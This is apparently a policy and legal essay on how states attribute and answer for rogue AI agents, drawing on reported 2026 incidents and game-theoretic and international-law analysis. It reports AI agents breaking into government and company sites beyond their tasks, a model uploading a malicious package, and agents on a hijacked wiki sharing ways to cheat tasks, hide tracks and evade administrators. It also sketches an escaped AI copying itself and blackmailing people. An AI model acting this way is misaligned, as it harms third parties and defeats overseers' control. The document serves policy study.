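The Canadian evidence is weaker. On 28 May and 9 June, agents sent 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada, 13 of which contained attempted attacks. The agents were apparently looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Cable and colleagues thought the methods resembled those of OpenAI's agents but would not confidently attribute the attempts to the company. *Rogue AI agents tried and failed to hack US and Canadian government* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the evidence pointed to agents from both Google and OpenAI.

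The target was the best sign that no state was involved, since a spy agency would probably not risk exposure for information about century-old divorces. The requests came through a public web archive in Portugal, so an official who relied on the location of the computers, as Estonia's ministers did in 2007, might have wrongly suspected somebody there.

Neither government treated the attempts as serious. The Department of Education said it had seen no impact on its services. Canada said there was no indication that its systems had been compromised, according to Reuters' *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, research firm says* (2026). Canada's is the only case here where a foreign government faced real doubt about who built the agents. It had little reason to find out, because the attempts had failed.

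Some news coverage also exaggerated the American incidents. AAP wrote that agents had "infiltrated" sites including that of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets. Cable and colleagues found that agents had aggressively probed that site and many others, but found no case in their data of agents reaching non-public information. The exaggeration did no harm in September, but during a blackout it could have made an accident look like a campaign against the state.

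### Break-ins during security tests

Claude models, like OpenAI's agents, broke into other people's systems. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents, all during cybersecurity tests, between 30 July and 9 September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic explained that it had told the models they were in a simulation, when they actually had internet access. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where strangers could have downloaded it.

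Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing, according to CNN. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. In these cases too, the agents were taking part in tests, and nobody had chosen the companies they hacked.

Security tests could cause more trouble between governments than research tasks like the Australian one. OpenAI's records of the Medicare break-in would show that somebody asked for spending figures, which is strong evidence that nobody wanted a break-in. The records of a security test would show people telling an AI to attack something. State C would have to believe that the intended target was imaginary before it could accept that the attack on its own systems was an accident. A developer could support its account by sharing the test's design and evidence that it had run the same test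 many times, but a state preparing a real attack might have similar records.

### What China's Ministry of State Security said

The most informative reaction from a rival of the United States was to an incident on a German website. In May and June, OpenAI agents took over DseWiki, a site that anyone can edit, and used it to exchange messages. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the agents left more than 15,000 edits, and that nobody outside OpenAI recognised what they were until late August. OpenAI acknowledged the incident on 5 September and said that more transparency was needed (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026).

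On 17 September China's Ministry of State Security, which handles espionage and counter-espionage, published an article about the incident on the messaging service WeChat, titled *“劫持”网站并偷建“地下论坛”，竟然是AI干的！* (2026, roughly "Hijacking a website and secretly building an 'underground forum': AI did it!"). The ministry identified OpenAI as American but did not accuse the US government of anything. It described agents that greeted each other as OpenAI researchers, shared ways to cheat on their tasks and hide their tracks, and made backup pages when the site's administrators deleted their posts. It presented this as evidence of fast-changing AI risks. The Chinese word it used for those risks, *anquan*, can mean safety or security.

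The ministry directed its criticism at companies. It wrote that they had known about the abnormal behaviour within weeks but had not promptly published the details or warned anyone, and that a similar incident had then occurred on another foreign platform. In the Chinese heading of that passage, the ministry accuses them of concealment. The English version, Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website* (2026), is milder and refers only to incidents that "are not disclosed promptly". The ministry advised people who use AI agents to limit what an agent is allowed to do, stop it if it misbehaves and keep the records.

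Relations between the two governments were already bad because of disputes over hacking and distillation. The ministry chose not to portray OpenAI's agents as American cyber weapons, though it could easily have done so.

The ministry lost little by its restraint, however. The website was German, and the ministry did not report that the agents had entered any Chinese system. An article warning citizens to be careful with AI agents is also more effective if it presents the danger as coming from the technology rather than from the US government. The ministry might write very differently about an agent inside a Chinese power company.

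The article could still matter in a later crisis. Officials who track foreign hackers may never have considered that an AI could act without orders, and the ministry, China's main civilian intelligence service, has now told the public that it can. It also warned that such agents can set up footholds across borders without the usual signs of an attack, which makes them harder to trace. If an American agent entered a Chinese network, someone in Beijing could cite the ministry to argue for waiting for more evidence.

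### How much these cases should change anyone's mind

Australia's reaction fits two views of how governments behave. The first is that they blame the company whenever an AI acts without orders. The second is that they blame the company when the harm is small and the builder state is a friend, but suspect the state in more serious cases. If Australia's reaction had a probability of 0.95 under the first view and 0.9 under the second, someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should raise the probability of the first from 0.50 to only about 0.51.

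The Chinese article is somewhat better evidence, because a government inclined to suspect Washington had a chance to say so. If the article had a probability of 0.8 under the first view and 0.6 under the second, it alone would raise the probability of the first view from 0.50 to about 0.57. All these numbers are illustrative, but they show why a few calm reactions offer little reassurance.

The known incidents are also a skewed sample, because they include only those that a developer admitted or that left traces in public records. If a government had found a rogue AI in its networks and mistaken it for a foreign spy, the case would be listed as espionage or kept secret, so a count of rogue AI incidents would miss it. Developers might uncover some of these mistakes if they reviewed their old test runs, as OpenAI did in August, and compared what they found with intrusions that governments had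 already blamed on someone else.

Developers' willingness to admit intrusions by their agents made attribution much easier in 2026. OpenAI searched its own records, found the Medicare break-in and reported it, though late. A company that feared prosecution or its own government might have kept quiet. Australia's planned penalties for slow reporting should encourage disclosure, but they may have little effect on a developer that does no business there.

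### What a hard test would look like

In a hard test, the victim and the builder state would be rivals, and the harm would be serious and ongoing. The victim would discover the attack before the developer said anything, and would have to decide whether to believe the developer's explanation. No publicly known incident had combined these conditions by early December 2026. Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it, but it was in the same country as the culprit. In Canada's case, the developer was unidentified, but there was no damage. China commented on a rival's AI, but as a bystander.

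A milder test may come sooner. An American agent looking for statistics could break into a Chinese ministry's website and do as little damage as the one in Australia did. If OpenAI then waited 83 days to report it, Chinese officials might think the delay gave American spies time to finish using the access, rather than blame poor procedures. It would be just as useful a test if a Chinese company's agent got into a US government portal.

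The victim's behaviour in the first few days would be the most informative part of either test. If it contacted the developer or asked the builder state for technical help before it had proof of an accident, that would be strong evidence that governments can blame a company even when the builder state is a rival. Expelling diplomats, retaliating against the builder state's networks or raising military readiness would be evidence against this, especially if the victim kept those measures in place after the developer showed it the records.

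## Why might a state hide a loss of control, or falsely claim one?

In the most serious incidents of 2026, the developer eventually said what its agents had done. A government in State A's position might not want its company to be so open. If the blackout was an accident, State A may be tempted to hide that, but it may also be tempted to claim an accident if it ordered the blackout. Each false claim of an accident makes honest admissions harder to believe, and a government that expects disbelief has less reason to admit anything.

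### Reasons to stay silent

Admitting the loss of control would reveal to every government that State A's leading AI company cannot control its own model. State C might demand compensation. A rival might decide that the company is too dangerous to leave alone and sabotage its data centres, or demand a say in how State A runs them. State A's voters might force a halt to training, and the country could then lose its technological lead.

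A state has more reason to hide a loss of control if somebody else is likely to be blamed. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that an AI let loose could use the methods of North Korea, which has stolen billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft. The AI could copy itself to scattered data centres, pay for them with stolen money and blackmail people using their private messages. Victims might well suspect North Korea, and State A's officials could hope that nobody corrected the mistake.

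### Why "we lost control" is cheap talk

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make without penalty or commitment. Suppose State C thinks it equally likely that State A ordered the blackout and that the AI was rogue. State A then announces that its company lost control. If that is true, the probability that State A would say so might be 0.6, since it might also have kept quiet. If State A ordered the blackout, it has an obvious motive to say the same thing, and the probability might again be 0.6. The announcement is equally likely in both cases, so State C should still put the probability that State A ordered the blackout at 0.5.

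Admitting a real loss of control can make State A look more guilty. If governments usually hide such accidents, an innocent State A might admit one with a probability of only 0.4, while a guilty one might falsely claim one with a probability of 0.8. An observer who initially put the probability of guilt at 0.5 would then raise it to 0.67 after the announcement.

A false claim of lost control is also plausible. Generous and colleagues point out that leading AI companies accept in their safety policies that future models could directly cause "large-scale devastation". A guilty government could quote those policies, and since the summer of 2026 it could also cite real break-ins.

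Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010) presents a model in which adversaries' diplomatic statements can change beliefs about their intentions, even though a state gives up little by making them. Threatened states in the model can do more than back down or stand firm, and Trager notes that real ones realign their alliances, build arms or strike first. A claim to have lost control could also provoke reactions that hurt State A, such as customers abandoning its AI companies. That would discourage some false claims, but a government that expected military retaliation would probably accept the lost business.

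### What would make the claim believable

State A can support its words with a costly signal, meaning an action that a guilty government would find harder to take than an innocent one. Let *B* be the value to State A of being believed. An action distinguishes the two cases if an innocent State A would lose less than *B* by taking it and a guilty State A would lose more than *B*. Paying State C a large sum does not distinguish them, because it costs the same whether or not State A ordered the attack. It shows only how much State A wants to be believed.

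| Evidence of innocence | Cost if the AI was rogue | Extra cost if State A ordered the attack | How State A could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing the developer's logs | Reveals secrets about the model and its customers | The logs may contain the order | Edit them, or give the order outside the company's systems |
| Sharing the model's parameters | Gives State C a valuable and dangerous model | State C can test whether the model attacks power grids unprompted | Hand over a different version |
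| Shutting down its own copies of the model | Lost business and research | Ends an operation it may want to continue | Wait until the attack has done its work |
| Accepting inspectors | Exposes its laboratories to foreigners | Inspectors may find the planners | Run the operation from another site |
| Suffering visible harm | The harm itself | Little, if it chose what to damage | Damage a few systems as cover |

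Logs are probably the best place to start, because State C can compare State A's logs with records of the same events held by the cloud provider in State B and the engineering firm in State D. A forger would have to make all three sets of records agree.

If State A shared the model's parameters, State C could give the model the engineering firm's original job many times and count how often it escapes. A few escapes would make an accident more plausible, though State A could have trained the model to escape. State C would also have a copy of the system that had just blacked out its grid, so even an innocent State A would probably refuse to share the parameters.

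A refusal is therefore weak evidence of guilt. Suppose an innocent State A would accept inspectors with probability 0.5 and a guilty one with probability 0.1. If State C initially put the probability of guilt at 0.5, acceptance would lower that estimate to 0.17, but refusal would raise it only to 0.64.

The timing of a warning can also be evidence of whether State A ordered the attack. If it had, warning State C before the power failed, and early enough for engineers to isolate the grid, would ruin the attack. A warning sent a day into the blackout would be much weaker evidence that State A hadn't ordered it.

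### How one attacker shelters the others

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models one defender and several potential attackers, where the defender cannot be sure who attacked it. At most one attacker, picked at random, gets an opportunity to strike. That attacker gains *x*, an amount only it knows, from attacking and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it.

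The defender then sees a noisy signal, which represents all its evidence, such as the targets, the servers and the style of the code. Because the signal is noisy, the defender may perceive an attack when there was none (a false alarm), miss a real attack (a detection failure) or blame the wrong attacker (a misidentification).

Retaliating is worth *y* to the defender if the target is guilty and *y* − 1 if it is innocent. The defender therefore retaliates when the probability that a suspect is guilty exceeds 1 − *y*. If *y* is 0.3, it needs to be more than 70 per cent sure of the suspect's guilt. An attacker strikes when *x* is greater than the increase in its own risk of retaliation.

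When one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects that attacker more, and everyone else less, after any attack. The others then run a smaller risk of retaliation. Baliga and colleagues prove that this never makes any of them attack less, and generally makes them attack more. They cite a report that Russian hackers used Iranian tools to break into organisations in the Middle East, taking advantage of Iran's reputation for hacking. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, written for a wider audience, they warn that an American focus on only China and Russia tempts other adversaries to be more aggressive.

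Better evidence can also weaken deterrence. In one of their examples, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only when it is more than 75 per cent sure who is responsible. At first it misses a third of Israeli attacks but retaliates whenever it detects something, which deters each country from some attacks. Iran then learns to detect the attacks it used to miss, but they look like Saudi attacks. Iran can no longer trust evidence against Saudi Arabia, so it stops acting on that evidence. The Saudis attack more, and because some of their attacks look Israeli, Iran loses confidence in its evidence against Israel too. In the end Iran never retaliates, and both countries attack at every opportunity.

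### Adding a rogue AI to the suspects

All the attackers in this model dislike retaliation. A rogue AI may be indifferent to it, so adding a rogue AI extends the model beyond what Baliga and colleagues proved. The closest equivalent in their work is a false alarm, because State C sees signs of a state attack when no state has attacked. They prove that reducing false alarms improves deterrence, so by the same reasoning rogue AIs should weaken it.

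Suppose 100 incidents all look like State A's work, but State A ordered 80 and third parties caused the other 20. State C requires 70 per cent certainty before it retaliates, so it retaliates against State A each time. If rogue AIs cause another 25 incidents that look the same, State A's share falls to 80 out of 125, or 64 per cent, and State C stops retaliating.

State A notices that attacks have become safer and orders more of them. If it ordered 150, its share of all attacks would rise to 77 per cent and State C would retaliate again. The two sides settle where State A orders 105 of a total of 150 attacks, exactly 70 per cent, and State C retaliates some of the time. The rogue AIs caused 25 incidents themselves and led State A to cause another 25. The real effect could be larger, because this example holds attacks by third parties at 20, and they would also have reason to attack more.

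An attacker could also usefully disguise itself as a rogue AI. In a model by Baliga and colleagues, an attacker that can imitate others prefers to imitate those that are aggressive and easy to identify, because evidence pointing to them is convincing. If rogue AIs become common and investigators publish a clear profile of how they behave, attackers will have a plausible culprit to blame and will know how to imitate it. They would also avoid the risk that a country they framed would find out and retaliate.

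State C could recover some deterrence by deciding its policy in advance. Baliga and colleagues find that a defender that can commit to a policy should retaliate more often after some kinds of evidence than it would otherwise want to, though perhaps less often when the attribution is especially ambiguous. State C could, for example, announce that it will impose sanctions on any builder state that refuses to help stop an attack, whoever started it. State C can observe a refusal without knowing who started the attack. But the policy might also punish governments that wanted to help but didn't know how.

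### Three accidents and their admissions

Governments have hidden other dangerous accidents, for anything from two days to almost 13 years.

| Accident | Government's first response | Admission | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, April 1979 | Blamed contaminated meat | February 1992, in private | Almost 13 years |
| Chernobyl reactor explosion, 26 April 1986 | Silence | 28 April 1986 | More than two days |
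| Indian missile fired into Pakistan, 9 March 2022 | Silence | 11 March 2022 | Two days |

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk because maintenance staff had not replaced a filter. At least 68 people died (Wampler and Blanton, 2001, *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*). The first report abroad appeared that October in an émigré newspaper. US analysts then re-examined satellite images from the spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the plant. On 24 March 1980 the Soviet news agency TASS attributed the deaths to a natural outbreak, in an article titled "A Germ of Lying".

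The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, so an honest account of the leak would also have exposed a programme that broke the treaty. Soviet authorities refused to let foreign investigators into the city, and the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. A state that lost control of an AI in a secret military project would have a similar reason to lie about the accident.

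The Soviet story about the meat held up for years. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had asked to review the evidence, told a US Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported it. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth to President George Bush in February 1992 and spoke about it publicly that May. Meselson's team was then able to visit the city. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) reported that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the plant. American intelligence analysts had suspected an accident since 1980, but they could not confirm it while Moscow kept investigators out.

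The Soviet government had much less time to hide the Chernobyl explosion, because the wind carried radiation abroad. Kyiv Post's *The discovery* describes how managers at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant sent about 800 people away from the site when they could not find the source of the radiation. Weather data then indicated that it came from the east. Moscow did not answer Swedish diplomats' questions until the evening of 28 April, when state television read a 14-second statement, according to Ukrinform's *Chornobyl*. Mikhail Gorbachev first addressed the country about the accident on 14 May and accused the West of exaggerating it, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Chernobyl Timeline*. By that September, governments had adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents.

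Chernobyl is better evidence about concealment than about misattribution, because nobody mistook the radiation for an attack. The closest precedent for State C's problem occurred in 2022.

### India's missile, March 2022

On the evening of 9 March 2022, an Indian cruise missile flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistani airspace and crashed near the city of Mian Channu. The Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India-Pakistan Missile Agreement* (2024) reports that this was the first time one nuclear-armed state's cruise missile had landed in another. Pakistan's military announced the crash on 10 March. India said nothing until 11 March, when it blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance and called the incident "deeply regrettable", according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022).

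In War on the Rocks' *The Curious Case of the Accidental Indian Missile Launch*, the political scientist Christopher Clary suggests several reasons for India's delay in disclosing the launch. India may have hoped that Pakistan wouldn't notice the missile or find the debris, which could reveal Indian technology. It also may not have known at first where the missile landed. A 1991 agreement required India to investigate such airspace violations promptly and inform Pakistan's air force of the results without delay.

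Pakistan doubted India's explanation. Its national security adviser, Moeed Yusuf, said it was "hard to believe anything this Indian government says" and wanted an investigation into whether the launch was intentional, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. On 12 March the foreign ministry asked whether India's armed forces or "some rogue elements" were handling the missile. It rejected an internal Indian inquiry as insufficient and demanded a joint one.

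Pakistan prepared to fire a similar missile back at India but held off because its first assessment suggested that something was amiss, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022). Clary cites media accounts that Pakistan considered retaliating until it found no meaningful damage at the crash site. *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* (Kimball, 2022) notes that the missile was unarmed, killed nobody and hit no military target, and that relations were fairly calm at the time. Clary thinks the same launch could have been catastrophic during the 2019 crisis, when the two countries' air forces were fighting.

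Pakistan therefore seems to have held back because of what it could see for itself. According to Bloomberg, Indian air force officials shut down the missile systems to prevent more launches, but India did not use the hotline between the two armies to tell Pakistan about the launch. The shutdown might have helped to convince Pakistan of India's innocence, but only if Pakistan had known about it. State A would likewise need to tell State C that it had shut down its models, and let State C check.

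India's account changed over time. In August 2022 it dismissed three officers it held mainly responsible, Janes (2022) reported. Pakistan rejected that finding too and repeated its demand for a joint inquiry. The Indian air force did not tell a court until March 2024 that the missile's combat connectors had been left attached to a junction box, according to Editorji's *IAF reveals what led to accidental BrahMos missile firing towards Pakistan* (2024). Engineers often need time to find a cause, so a changing story doesn't prove that a government is lying. State A would be wiser to announce the loss of control at once and say it does not yet know the cause.

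### The case for admitting it early

If State C can identify the model, State A will probably come under suspicion whatever it says. An early admission lets the two countries' engineers work together while the AI is still fairly easy to contain. It also protects State A from the charge that it tolerated the AI's actions. The case for admitting the loss of control is weaker if the model is open-weight or the evidence points to another country, because State A might never be found out.

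Whether State A admits a loss of control also depends on how State C treats an admission. Suppose State C imposes a penalty of 100 on any state it catches ordering an attack or hiding an accident. If State A lost control and says nothing, it has a 0.3 chance of being caught, so its expected penalty is 30. It will admit the accident only if the penalty for an admitted accident is below 30.

If State A ordered the attack and says nothing, it has a 0.5 chance of being caught, for an expected penalty of 50. If it falsely claims an accident, it receives the penalty for an accident and still has a 0.2 chance of being caught, which adds 20 to the expected penalty. Lying therefore lowers the expected penalty if the accident penalty is below 30. In this example, any accident penalty low enough to encourage honest admissions also encourages false ones.

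With better investigation, an accident penalty could encourage an innocent State A to disclose a loss of control without rewarding a guilty one for lying. If the chance of exposing a false claim rose to 0.4, a guilty State A would lie only if the penalty were below 10, so a penalty between 10 and 30 would achieve both aims.

Governments could also make it less humiliating to admit a loss of control by agreeing beforehand that any country might lose control of an AI. Three American researchers made part of this case in Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026. In *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026), they argue that neither the United States nor China can manage the risks of AI alone, and that working together on them "is not a concession".

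### When the government does not know

State A's government can't admit a loss of control that its company has hidden from it. The company may fear lawsuits, fines and lost customers, while the government worries more about rivals and foreign retaliation. The government may want to warn State C while the company still hopes to fix the problem quietly, or the company may want to warn its foreign customers while the government orders it not to.

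State bodies hide things from their own leaders too. Yeltsin was the Communist Party chief in the Sverdlovsk region when the anthrax escaped, and he believed that the KGB and the military had lied to him about the cause. State A's president could deny an accident in good faith and have to retract the denial a week later. By then, State C may assume that any new explanation is another lie.

Officials may also fail to understand what a company tells them. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that two exercises run by their institute revealed a gap in knowledge about the consequences of a loss of control. AI laboratories were working on the details, while policymakers lacked general awareness of the problem.

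Reporting rules are one way to keep governments informed. The September 2025 US Senate bill that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe would make loss of control a type of incident that the Department of Energy may need to evaluate. California went further that month with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, and 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The European Union's code of practice asks the companies that sign it to send a first report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

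These deadlines start only when the company discovers the incident, and OpenAI did not record its June break-in at the Australian website until August. The reports also go to the company's regulators, who may not pass them on to a foreign victim. In the blackout, a two-day rule could ensure that State A's government knew while the power was still out. It could then warn State C, and would find it harder to claim ignorance later.

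## When does a state answer in law for an AI it built or hosts?

State A is probably not legally responsible for the blackout if a private company's AI caused it without orders. It could still be responsible for its own failure to prevent or stop the harm, and so could State B. If State A's armed forces were running the AI, the blackout probably counts as State A's own act, even if its generals had forbidden any attack on the power grid.

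### When conduct counts as the state's own

The main rules are in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. Courts and governments treat much of the text as customary law (law formed by what states do and accept as binding), though it is not a treaty. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when an action or omission is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

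States do not normally answer for what private people and companies do. Article 4 makes a state answer for its organs, from the army to a village police station. Article 5 adds bodies that national law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a private firm guarding prisoners, but only while they use those powers. Article 8 covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Article 11 covers conduct that a state later "acknowledges and adopts" as its own.

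| Who was running the AI | Is the blackout State A's act? |
|---|---|
| A private company or its customer, for business | No |
| A company that State A hired to spy on State C | Only if State A directed or controlled the operation and the attack on the grid was part of it |
| A company to which State A's law gives public powers, such as policing networks | Probably, if it was using those powers, even if it exceeded them |
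| State A's armed forces or a government laboratory | Probably, even if they broke their orders |
| A private company, but State A then uses the blackout to put pressure on State C | Probably, at least from that point on |

Government ownership of the company would not be enough to make the state responsible. In 1987 the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal refused to treat a seizure of property by Iran's state oil company as Iran's act, because nobody had proved that the government used its ownership to direct the seizure.

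The best-known example of adoption is the occupation of the US embassy in Tehran, which began in November 1979. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, held Iran responsible for the first phase of the occupation only because it had failed to protect the embassy. The Court treated the occupation as Iran's own act from the point when Ayatollah Khomeini announced that it would continue in order to put pressure on Washington. State A would not adopt the AI's attack merely because its president said that State C deserved the blackout. It probably would if it could stop the AI but offered to do so only if State C withdrew its troops. State A can admit that its company lost control, and apologise, without adopting the attack, provided it does not claim the AI's conduct as its own.

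### Effective control and overall control

In the 1980s the United States financed, trained and armed the contras, who were fighting Nicaragua's government. In 1986 the Court held the United States responsible for its own support of the contras but not for their abuses in general. To establish responsibility for the abuses, Nicaragua had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which they took place.

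The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test in the Tadić case of 1999. The test required only "overall control" of an armed group, which meant helping to plan and supervise its military operations as well as funding and equipping it. The tribunal was trying an individual, and it needed the test to decide whether the war in Bosnia was international.

In 2007, the International Court of Justice ruled on the genocide at Srebrenica. It found that Serbia had given the Bosnian Serbs considerable military and financial support, but it did not attribute the killings to Serbia. Antonio Cassese, one of the Tadić judges, recounts that the Court applied the effective control test rather than overall control, partly because the tribunal had developed overall control for a different question. One judge, in a dissent published by the International Court of Justice (2007), thought overall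 control more appropriate when a state and an armed group share the aim of committing international crimes.

Under either test, a state would usually not answer for a private company's rogue AI. Effective control would require State A to have directed the attack on the grid, and overall control would require it to have helped plan and supervise the company's operations, but it did neither. Even the dissenting judge's approach would not help State C, since State A and the AI had no common purpose. Article 8 also refers to a "person or group of persons", so State C would have to show that State A controlled the people running the AI. In the invented case, those people work for an engineering firm in State D.

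The result is less clear if State A hired a company to spy on State C and the company's AI went on to attack the grid. State A would answer for the attack if it effectively controlled the operation, even if the AI ignored its instructions, but probably not if the attack had escaped its control or clearly went beyond the mission. State A could therefore be in a better legal position hiring a contractor than sending its own forces on the same mission, which gives it a reason to outsource risky operations.

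State C would also need strong evidence. In the Srebrenica case, the Court required "fully conclusive" proof of charges of exceptional gravity and applied the same standard to attribution. A court might accept weaker evidence for a blackout, but State C would still have to prove the link to State A's government, which is the hardest thing for investigators to establish.

### If State A's own forces ran the AI

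Under Article 7, a state answers for its organs even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. In the Caire case, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French citizen, took him to a barracks and shot him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible in 1929 because the officers had acted under cover of their rank and used means that the rank gave them.

Nayak, Malik and colleagues argue in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) that the same reasoning covers AI. If a military cyber command fields a system, the state answers for what the system does, whether a person or a machine carried out the act. Otherwise a government could avoid responsibility by automating its attacks.

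States have also paid for accidents with weapons. An AI that strays from its mission may be more like a faulty weapon than like the Mexican officers, who chose to break the rules. In 1906 a bullet from rifle practice on a French warship killed an American officer whose ship was entering a Chinese harbour. The United States accepted that the death was an accident but blamed a lack of precautions, and obtained reparation.

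A government laboratory that is part of the state is in the same position as the army, even if its work is purely scientific or commercial. If the laboratory is a separate corporation, State C would have to rely on Article 5 or 8.

State C must also show that the blackout breached an obligation. It could argue that State A violated its sovereignty, but the United Kingdom doubts that sovereignty alone prohibits cyber operations. State C could also claim unlawful intervention, which means coercing another state, but coercion is hard to show when nobody chose the target. Whether the blackout amounted to a use of force is a separate dispute.

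Some proposed standards would make the loss of control itself a fault. The German think tank interface lists it as one of seven "red flags" that a state-backed cyber operation has become irresponsible. But State C could not base a legal claim on this policy proposal alone.

### Due diligence and whether it binds

State C may have a better claim based on what States A and B failed to do. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and 44 sailors died. The Court never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Due diligence* quotes the Court as saying that every state has an obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts contrary to other states' rights.

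The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study by legal experts of how international law applies to cyber operations, treats this duty as binding in cyberspace. Governments have been more cautious. In 2015, a UN group of government experts included a similar rule in its voluntary norms, under which states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts using information technology. According to CSIS's *Creating Accountability for Global Cyber Norms*, the norms became politically binding when all UN members endorsed them in 2021. A political commitment lets State C accuse State B of breaking a promise, but it does not by itself entitle State C to claim compensation or take countermeasures.

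The Cyber Law Toolkit names 12 states that regard cyber due diligence as a legal obligation, including Australia, France, Germany and Japan. The African Union took the same view in 2024. The Toolkit lists Israel, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and Canada among the states that describe due diligence as a voluntary norm. Most governments have not published a view of their own; the Council of Europe counts 35 states and two international organisations that have issued statements on how international law applies in cyberspace.

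Opponents of a binding duty argue that due diligence developed in fields like environmental law, where a government usually controls or supervises the source of the harm, such as a polluting power plant, whereas most of the internet is privately owned. This objection is weaker for large AI data centres, which are few, conspicuous and dependent on public electricity supplies, than for an AI hiding on a few rented computers, as in State B.

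Coco and de Souza Dias argue in *'Cyber Due Diligence'* that states have a patchwork of protective obligations online, even if they haven't accepted a special cyber rule. State C might therefore have a claim under human rights law or the rules on cross-border harm, even against a government that denies a general duty of care online.

The wording matters more for a rogue AI than for human hackers. The Court referred to acts contrary to other states' rights, while the UN norm refers to "internationally wrongful acts", which only a state can normally commit. State B could argue that the norm does not apply to the blackout because no state caused it. Costa Rica's position would close this gap because it recognises a duty to prevent significant cross-border harm whoever or whatever causes it, even if the activity behind it was lawful.

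### What State B must do once it knows

Under the national positions that treat the duty as binding, State B can break it only if it knows about the harm or, in several of them, has reason to know. Merely having the AI run on its territory is not enough, and State B does not have to monitor every computer. State C can remove most doubt about whether State B knows by sending it the addresses of the machines and the evidence linking them to the blackout.

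State B must then take the measures that are reasonable for a country with its resources. It would probably have to contact the cloud provider, have the machines isolated and preserve their logs. Austria holds that a state must at least inform the injured state. Estonia says states should try to develop ways to help the victim identify and investigate the attack. State B breaches its duty if it refuses to investigate, but not if it tries in good faith and fails.

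The harm also has to be serious. Denmark excludes mere inconvenience, and the Czech Republic includes serious interference with critical infrastructure even if it causes no physical damage. A long blackout would almost certainly qualify. The Medicare break-in in Australia might not, and even if it did, the US government would also have had to know about it.

Delay makes State B's position worse because, under Article 14, a breach of a duty to prevent an event lasts as long as the event continues. Denmark and the Czech Republic say that a failure of diligence can justify countermeasures. Before taking them, State C would normally have to call on State B to act and offer to negotiate, though Article 52 allows it to take urgent measures to preserve its rights.

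State C may still struggle to get compensation. In the Srebrenica case, the Court found that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide but awarded no money because Bosnia had not proved that action by Serbia would have averted the killings. State B could argue that switching off its computers would have made no difference because the AI had already copied itself elsewhere. Under Article 39, State C's own negligence, such as leaving a known weakness in the grid's software unrepaired, could also reduce the payment.

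### Does the builder state have a duty of care?

State A has a weaker connection to the computers in State B, but the AI was developed in State A. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states must guard against threats to life from AI developed within their borders, including threats to people abroad. It bases this argument on human rights law and on an opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights that states can be responsible for significant cross-border damage from activities originating in their territory.

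The opinion concerned environmental damage, and no court has applied it to a rogue AI. If courts accepted the argument, State C would ask whether State A had required its company to test the model, secure it and report accidents. Good rules could protect State A from liability even if they failed to prevent the blackout.

Once State A learns of the loss of control, it could be expected to order the company to revoke the AI's access and help State C's engineers. It can do much less about an open-weight model once the company has published it, so the main question would be whether State A should have allowed publication.

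### Could State A plead force majeure?

If the AI belonged to State A's armed forces, State A might admit that the blackout was its act but claim force majeure under Article 23. This defence applies when an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond the state's control makes it materially impossible to meet an obligation, not just harder or more expensive. A typical example is a storm that drives a military aircraft into foreign airspace.

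State A could say that its officers tried everything and could not stop the AI. But it would struggle to call the escape unforeseen, since AI companies had warned of such events and agents had broken into other countries' systems in 2026. Article 23 also rules out the defence if the situation is due to the state's own conduct or the state assumed the risk, and State A built the agent, gave it hacking tools and sent it into foreign networks.

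State A's best reply would be that it contributed to the loss of control unwittingly and in good faith, since such a contribution does not always defeat the defence. This reply might succeed if an unknown flaw in someone else's software had released a well-tested agent, but probably not if the officers had ignored warnings from their own tests. State A would also have the burden of proving its excuse, so it might have to show State C its records.

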